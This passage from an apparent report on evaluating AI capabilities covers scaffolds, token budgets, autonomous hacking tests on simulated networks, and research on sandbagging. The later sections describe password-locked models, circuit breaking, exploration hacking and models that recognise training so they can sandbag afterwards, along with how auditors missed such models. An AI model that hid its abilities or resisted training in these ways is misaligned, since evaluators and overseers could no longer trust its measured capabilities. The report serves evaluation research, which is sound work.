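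In the most extreme cases, the new scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, it improved some models and harmed others. After allowing for the benchmark and the price of each run, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in scores than models did. But most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the scaffold's effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's, and a scaffold made for one benchmark may not help on others.

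*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the scaffold affected success less than the model did. It ran three open-weight models (models anyone can download) in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The last two shares make the effects look smaller than they are, because most of the variation between single runs comes from luck or the difficulty of the task. If about half the runs succeed, 0.3% corresponds to a typical difference of around 3 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% to around 8 points between models. The scaffold affected cost more than success. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

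Small tests can make scaffolds look more important than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 percentage points. That was a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, and the noise from running each task only once was about 2 tasks.

Many people use leaderboards only to see which system is best, so changes in score don't matter to them if the order stays the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found something like this on the HAL and Terminal-Bench leaderboards. Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold, chose a small set of tasks using the other agents' results, and tried to predict how the held-out agents would do on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks, the predicted order was right for about 90% of pairs of agents. The predicted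 scores were much less accurate, and on one web-browsing benchmark they were worse than predicting the average score for every agent. A scaffold that lowers every score by ten points would have this effect, because it would make the predicted scores wrong without changing the order.

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether one model stays ahead of another when both change scaffold. On GAIA, a given pair of models kept its order only 58% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is compatible with Ndzomga's result, which is about the ranking of agents, each consisting of a model together with its scaffold.

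Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured both with HAL's data. They use "reliability" in a statistical sense, for how far a ranking reflects lasting differences and not the accidents of a particular test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed packages scored between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Their formula for ranking models is:

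reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, S is the variation that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds, and R is the rest. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but doesn't change S/s. If M and S are equal and testers use two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks they add. Six scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.86.

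On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark where models ranked least reliably, an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are imprecise because two or three scaffolds per benchmark are few for estimating how much scaffolds differ. But they support Hardy and colleagues' advice to test the same models in several scaffolds before ranking them. Gundlach and colleagues would measure a model's everyday performance in the scaffold people use, and its maximum performance by its best result across several scaffolds.

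### Tools and training

These results conflict less given what the scaffolds supplied, because a scaffold matters a great deal when it lacks something the task needs. GAIA questions need information from the web, and Starace's scaffolds gave models different ways to get it. METR's tasks and those in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* depend mostly on a command line, which every scaffold in those comparisons had. One of the three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files, but most scores differed little between the scaffolds.

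Giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case from the company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that complicated scaffolds were not reliably better than simple ones.

The survey also suggests that newer models may depend less on the scaffold. GPT-4o solved 23% of a set of software problems in one scaffold and 39% in another, while results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. This comparison is rough because it combines two versions of Opus and uses figures from different teams. Opus 4.7's results on GAIA are another reason not to generalise from it.

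Training is the other likely influence. A model that learned to use tools in one scaffold may handle another's commands less well, as METR suspected with o1. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than in the public scaffold SWE-agent. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and they speculate, without direct evidence, that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code. A developer's scaffold may instead be better engineered, and readers can seldom tell from public comparisons which part of it raised the score. If training in Claude Code gave Claude a large advantage on every kind of task, METR should have seen some sign of it with Opus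 4.5.

### Whether METR's scaffolds understate real use

In April 2026 the LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's chart of time horizons had underestimated the best available AI since May 2025. It said that programmers had seen a dramatic improvement during 2025, and that much of it came from Claude Code and Codex, which METR didn't test. OpenAI described GPT-5.3 as optimised for Codex or similar environments. The post also criticised the wide confidence intervals and the shortage of long tasks.

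A reader pointed out that METR had tested both products, and the critics corrected the post. One of them still found the result surprising, because scores on Terminal-Bench vary a lot between scaffolds. Lawrence Chan replied for METR that it had also tried other scaffolds from the research literature. Chan agreed that the task set had too few long tasks, and said that Opus 4.6's horizon was already beyond what METR could measure accurately with that set.

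METR's comparison counters the claim that it had overlooked a much better scaffold for its own tasks. The critics have a stronger case when they question how much effort METR puts into each model. According to Starace, METR's original paper on time horizons reports two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold work for two of its models and less for the others, and treats the results as reasonable lower bounds.

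METR's finding about Claude Code and Codex came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and it may not hold for newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR also didn't try to reproduce the way most programmers work. Its tasks run without human help, while Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check on the agent and correct it. METR thinks this may be why the products did no better in its test. When Codex ends a run by offering to save its changes, a programmer can accept, or can reply that the program still doesn't work and have the agent try again. In METR's test, the run ended there, and the scoring program graded GPT-5's work as it stood.

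## Scores that rise with the token budget

Many runs end because the agent has used up its tokens. The scoring program finds no answer or finished work and records a failure, just as it would for a wrong answer. An agent that was one command away from finishing gets the same zero as one that had been making no progress for hours. The tallest towers in Apple's puzzle test are a simple example, because their solutions could not fit within the output limit.

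Testers can tell the two apart by setting a large budget and noting how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. For any smaller budget t:

success at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

Suppose ten runs each have a budget of 10 million tokens. Three succeed within the first million, three more succeed later, and four never do. The score is 60%, but a test with a cap of 1 million would have reported 30%. (This assumes that the agents don't pace themselves to suit the budget.)

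If the success rate is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the score depends on where the testers stopped and is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the success rate has levelled off, extra tokens no longer help, which suggests a limit of the model in that setup. But the setup itself can also cause a plateau, for example if the scaffold doesn't retain earlier work or a time limit ends the run before the tokens run out.

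### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) contains curves of this kind for seven benchmarks. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test hacking, they used data AISI had already collected on a partly different set of models.

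The researchers combined three simple methods. They raised the token budget, in some cases more than a hundredfold. They used context compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its earlier work to replace the full record when its context window fills up. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, but ended the run if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

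The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that testers typically use and the study's budget.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
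| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software issues | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8 points, so the average gain is between one and two extra problems.

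The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on the software tasks rose by about 25% by 10 million. Terminal-Bench scores were also still rising at 10 million tokens. The last step, from 7.3 to 10 million, increased the budget by only 37%, and if scores kept rising at the rate seen over that step, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points.

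When the model was getting feedback, 39% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs had run out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro almost none had, and nearly all the failures came after the model began repeating itself. A bigger budget can't help a run that ended for another reason, though a different rule about repetition might.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models leveled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models mostly kept rising. Giving every model the same small budget can therefore hide progress between generations.

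HealthBench, which grades a model's replies against doctors' scoring guides, was the clear exception. All six curves flattened within the typical 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the grading model may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the scaffold may have been a poor fit for the task. They couldn't tell which was right. AISI suggests a more general explanation, that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. The models had no tools on HealthBench, so they had little to check their work against, but they also had none on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 12 points.

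Feedback explains part of that rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold reported whether the model's answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. People who ask a hard question rarely have the answer to check against, so McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic for work that a computer can check, such as code and formal proofs.

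Even the 8.3 points may be more than a user would gain, because the study counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. A model could give the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still pass. For the same reason, the curves could never fall, even if longer runs made the final answers worse. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They dropped most on HealthBench, because the models often wrote a good reply and then made it worse.

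### More attempts

Testers can spend extra tokens on one longer attempt, in which the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, or on several fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. It therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time.

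As with repeated samples from GPT-3, the 89% is useful only to someone who can recognise a success. If a patient gets ten diagnoses, two of them right, and picks one at random, the chance of picking a right one is still 20%.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a 20% chance of solving the task. A benchmark score of 20% could instead mean that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, and then ten attempts at each task would still give 20%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases.

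McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (Hard) | 50 | 78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42 | 61 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66 | 72 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67 | 70 |
| FrontierMath | 63 | 65 |

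On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% to 61% over ten attempts. It would have risen to more than 99% if the attempts had been independent and the models had had the same chance on every question. The shorter attempts account for some of the shortfall, but there were probably many questions the models could not answer however often they tried.

Fresh attempts improved results most on HealthBench, where longer attempts had barely helped. For this comparison, the researchers counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1, the median for all runs. Models' replies varied enough that at least one of ten often succeeded, but a user would need medical knowledge to identify it.

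On the three benchmarks where the agent works with tools, splitting the token budget across several attempts helped only when the budget was large, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models sometimes did worse with ten short attempts, as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did on FrontierMath.

### Hacking tests

Success in hacking is usually easy to recognise. Many tests use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target system, so both the agent and the scoring program can tell when it has succeeded. An attacker can also keep trying, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders.

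Two results from 2024 showed how much capability testers could miss. Google's Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71% with a scaffold that gave the model better tools and more room to reason. Later that year Palisade Research, a nonprofit, scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles on which earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Palisade used a fairly plain agent with ordinary tools and several attempts per puzzle. Palisade also had newer models than the team that scored 29%, so elicitation doesn't explain the whole difference.

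Results like these can also be too high if testers tune their methods on the tasks they use for the final score, so AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends separating practice tasks from held-out tasks, as METR does.

By 2026 the size of the token budget had become a major concern. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens, so testers may not be able to afford to find the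 highest score a model can reach.

A single run with the full 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as agents use tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would pay least per success at the budget where this cost is lowest, but a tester who stops there will miss tasks that need a larger budget.

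A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. For hacking tasks, AISI estimates the time horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. An earlier AISI update put the longest of these hacking tasks at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

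The token cap can determine whether a test records any successes. An attack on AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that scores did not plateau as the budget rose, either on this network or on a simulated industrial control system. McFadyen and colleagues, whose data included some newer models, found plateaus on The Last Ones for two of five models, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

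Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, called this a 70% failure rate and estimated the cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success, against $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert who would need 14 hours and succeed the first time. If the expert needed 20 hours, which is AISI's figure, the cost would be $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model's. The failure rate matters to a company that uses the model to test its own security, but an attacker who can afford ten independent attempts at a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of getting in at least once.

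### The UK's hardest test network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) gives the time and cost in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

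| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI left that run out of the score. Counting it as a failure would have made the score 92%, although the fault had nothing to do with the model.

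GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it could do the task and did it consistently under these conditions, though its true success rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is weaker evidence of what it can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

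The scores may be too high as a measure of breaking in from outside, because a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold in the network. The scores are still good evidence of what the models can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The mistake probably doesn't explain why the Astra models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since all three appear to have had the same head start.

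Nobody was defending the network during the test, so it also can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to doubt that they would. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored 52% and 51% on tasks that test evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and AISI's models had a head start.

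## Models trained to hide an ability

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on AISI's hardest network may understate its ability, but nobody has a separate record of that ability to compare the score with. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. They can then measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovers.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a model to hide an ability. The model learned to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy the answers of a much weaker model when it didn't, so it appears weak to anyone without the password.

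The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training prompts that called for weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model had to learn to respond to one phrase and ignore other odd ones.

The score with the password gives a ceiling, and researchers can grade an elicitation method by how close it gets without the password:

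recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% without its password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

*Password-locked models*, a forum post by Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models, which are to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to find out how well an organisation could hide what its models can do, as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. METR has also suggested trying out an evaluation protocol on a password-locked model.

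### How much training it took

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then fine-tuned the models, without the password, on demonstrations, which are good answers to other problems of the same kind.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one |
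| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | A few helped a lot, but scores stayed well below the ceiling |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 15,439 | A few hundred |

On every task except MMLU, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. The demonstrations probably caused the shortfall on explaining faulty code, because fine-tuning on answers from the researchers' own strongest model brought scores very close to the ceiling.

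Poor demonstrations limited how much of the hidden ability could be recovered, no matter how many were used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama but often far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

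Training that unlocked one subject usually unlocked others too. When the researchers locked a model on both code and mathematics, training it on one also restored the other, even if each had its own password. On MMLU, how far the unlocking spread varied by subject.

Testers who can't write good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer. If so, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes. In the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model attempted 640 problems, software picked the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. Repeating this 50 times recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks, but did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at maths.

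Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a locked model gets 5% of problems right, a round of 640 attempts produces about 32 correct answers. If it gets one in a thousand right, more than half of the rounds produce none. As expected, reinforcement learning also failed on models locked to output random tokens.

### Harder locks

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and adds to it. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to this state to try to change the model's behaviour without further training.

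Circuit breaking makes a password lock harder to undo by steering. Researchers train a password-locked model again so that its internal state in the middle layers points away from its earlier value whenever the password is absent. Tan, Le and Williams-King report in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) that steering largely failed on models like this, which Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

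Tan and colleagues locked three models in four ways and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. They found a direction by averaging the difference between a model's internal state when it answered honestly and when it was locked. Then they ran the locked model and, at a single layer, reset its internal state along that direction to the honest value. They counted a run as a success if this recovered at least 70% of the ability.

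| Lock | Successful runs | Typical recovery, by model |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that tells the model to answer wrongly | 3 of 3 | 85–92% |
| Fine-tuning with a password | 12 of 15 | 85–100% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers during a test | 13 of 15 | 93–99% |
| Circuit breaking | 0 of 15 | 1–5% |

Their explanation is that early layers record a signal to underperform, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Changing the signal works only between those two points, because later layers rewrite the signal if it is changed too early, and the answer is already determined if it is changed too late. In a circuit-broken model, every layer in the middle band both records the signal and uses it to some extent, so there is no point between the two steps at which to change it.

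To find the direction, though, Tan and colleagues had to run each model in its honest state. For a password-locked model, that requires the password, which an outside tester wouldn't have.

Their other technique has a similar weakness. They stored the internal values that the password produces and inserted them into runs without it, which fully recovered the hidden ability, even in circuit-broken models. They also proved that this gives the same answers as typing in the password, so the full recovery isn't surprising. The more interesting result is that values from a wrong password, DEPLOYMENT-0000 instead of DEPLOYMENT-7731, worked just as well. Someone who guessed the rough format could probably have unlocked these models with an ordinary prompt. Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, Tan and colleagues did not include wrong passwords in the training, which may be why the password didn't have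 to be exact.

### Recovering an ability or teaching it

A better score after fine-tuning may mean that the training taught the model the ability. With a password-locked model, researchers can use the password to prove that the ability was already there. They can't do this with ordinary models, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would not have produced on its own.

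Whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it matters for safety, because people with few resources may be able to unlock an ability the model already has, while teaching a new one takes more data and computing (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*).

The number of examples is the best clue. A model can learn from one sample program what sort of answer the tester wants, but not how to program. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one demonstration is enough to show the model which kind to give.

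Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurement. A model's surprise at a correct answer is −log2 of the probability it gave that answer, in bits. Testers record the surprise at each training example just before the model learns from it, and compare it with the finished model's average surprise at new examples:

information absorbed = the sum, over all training examples, of (surprise before training on the example − the finished model's average surprise)

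Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a surprise of 2 bits per question, and both finish training at 0.2 bits. The first gets there after a single example, so it has absorbed 1.8 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so it has absorbed about 900 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability already.

Experiments support the idea that recovery takes very little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the missing performance. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold 400 bytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge.

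A fast improvement can mislead if the model is only learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring surprise only at the answer, not at the words around it.

As a second check, testers can give the same demonstrations to a control model that they know lacks the ability. If it improves just as much, it is probably learning the ability from them. To find out whether a model was sandbagging, testers need to compare it with an honest model of about the same strength. Suppose one demonstration raises the suspect model's score from 40% to 70% and the honest model's from 40% to 60%. Most of the suspect model's gain then has a cause other than sandbagging, such as a confusing answer format.

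### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this second control matters. Researchers at AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify those two.

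The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal state. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. It had also given models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which set off the probes.

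The blue team then got up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right 81% of the time. A single correct demonstration fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

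Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on the test's own tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not testers can detect it. This makes sense when the goal is to learn how dangerous a model could be, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the model was hiding something. Ten models across a practice game and the final are also too few to estimate how often either approach works.

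### What elicitation can put a limit on

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to establish the most that people could get a model to do. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to establish the most that the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers behaviour it didn't show in testing.

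The limit on people depends on a comparison of labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The comparison goes out of date when someone publishes a better scaffold, so the developer has to repeat the test. Repeating the test works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers. Once anyone can download the model, the contractors would have to keep ahead of the whole research community.

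Using more contractors doesn't solve the other problem, because a model might underperform for all of them. Barnett and Thiergart raised the same worry about models acting on their own. Redwood sets out two arguments a developer could use in reply.

The argument from prompting starts with a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to carry out any request. The developer lists the ways this model might underperform, then argues that the training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The list may be incomplete. The training should remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as a reluctance to do harm, but it could miss sandbagging that occurs on only a few important tests.

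The developer then needs separate evidence that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely, for example that the model can't think of the strategy, or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models. According to the Redwood post, models of its time were incapable of targeted sandbagging, but that is harder to assume now. Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025 that leading models could sometimes recognise tests and imitate weaker systems. Trends don't help much with unusual skills. For example, nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling a probe.

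The argument from fine-tuning assumes that a model that sandbags on the test also sandbags on the training tasks, where training can correct it. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of them, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning their sandbagging models on tasks where the models already did their best had no useful effect.

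The training must also penalise underperformance, so somebody has to demonstrate or recognise work as good as the model's best. This is hard when the model is better than its supervisors or works differently from them. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that learned to imitate the experts might do worse.

Finally, the penalty has to change the behaviour. A model could keep reinforcement learning from working by never trying the approaches that would succeed, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Exploration Hacking*. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones.

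Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested several of these weak points together in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers, then tried to restore its performance using only weaker models as supervisors and ten answers they had verified. The figures come from The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

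| Training | Ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 40% on mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost nothing on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on Llama's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| The same, when the model could tell training from real use | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

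Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor. Fine-tuning the model first got it to give some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. The last row is the most worrying for the fine-tuning argument, because a model that can recognise training can perform well during it and sandbag again afterwards.

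### Planted and natural hiding

All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their locks may be easier to open than natural ones. They had trained their models to do the tasks well, which probably made the good answers easier to recover. Fine-tuning also tends to make shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. To check this, they trained small models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning, but still did not need many demonstrations.

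Planted sandbagging could also be harder to detect than real sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that their models learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing. A model that planned to sandbag might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when testers tried to stop it.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that their results are less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging, because when a model fails innocently, the good answer may be less accessible. Their tests also exclude any gains from tools or a scaffold, which made much of the difference for o1-preview. So the finding that one demonstration can unlock a program-writing model doesn't show that one would have fixed GPT-4o's failures as an agent.

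Redwood points out that researchers can only hide an ability they have already observed, so even with better locks, these experiments can't show whether a method would recover an ability that nobody has ever seen.

Few natural cases are available for comparison. UK AISI found no overt signs of sandbagging in real testing runs of frontier models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the blue team in the auditing game also read its models' answers and missed one that was sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) looked for a less obvious sign by adding random noise to a model's parameters, which can disrupt the sandbagging and reveal the hidden ability.

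*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging without needing to know a model's true ability. It gives the model harmless data-analysis questions and a warning that answering more than ten correctly will lead to training that removes dangerous skills and significantly weakens the model. The model is told that it has answered ten correctly so far. If it does worse with the warning than without it, testers have evidence that it tends to sandbag when it expects a high score to have consequences, but not that it sandbagged on any other test.

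## Health and voting questions asked by the public

A laboratory score is more likely to overstate than understate how well a chatbot helps the public with questions about symptoms or voting rules, because people may leave out information the model needs or fail to recognise a good answer. Testers who look for hidden abilities have the opposite worry, that a score is too low.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for medical advice in an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, first appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

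### Chatbots as medical advisers

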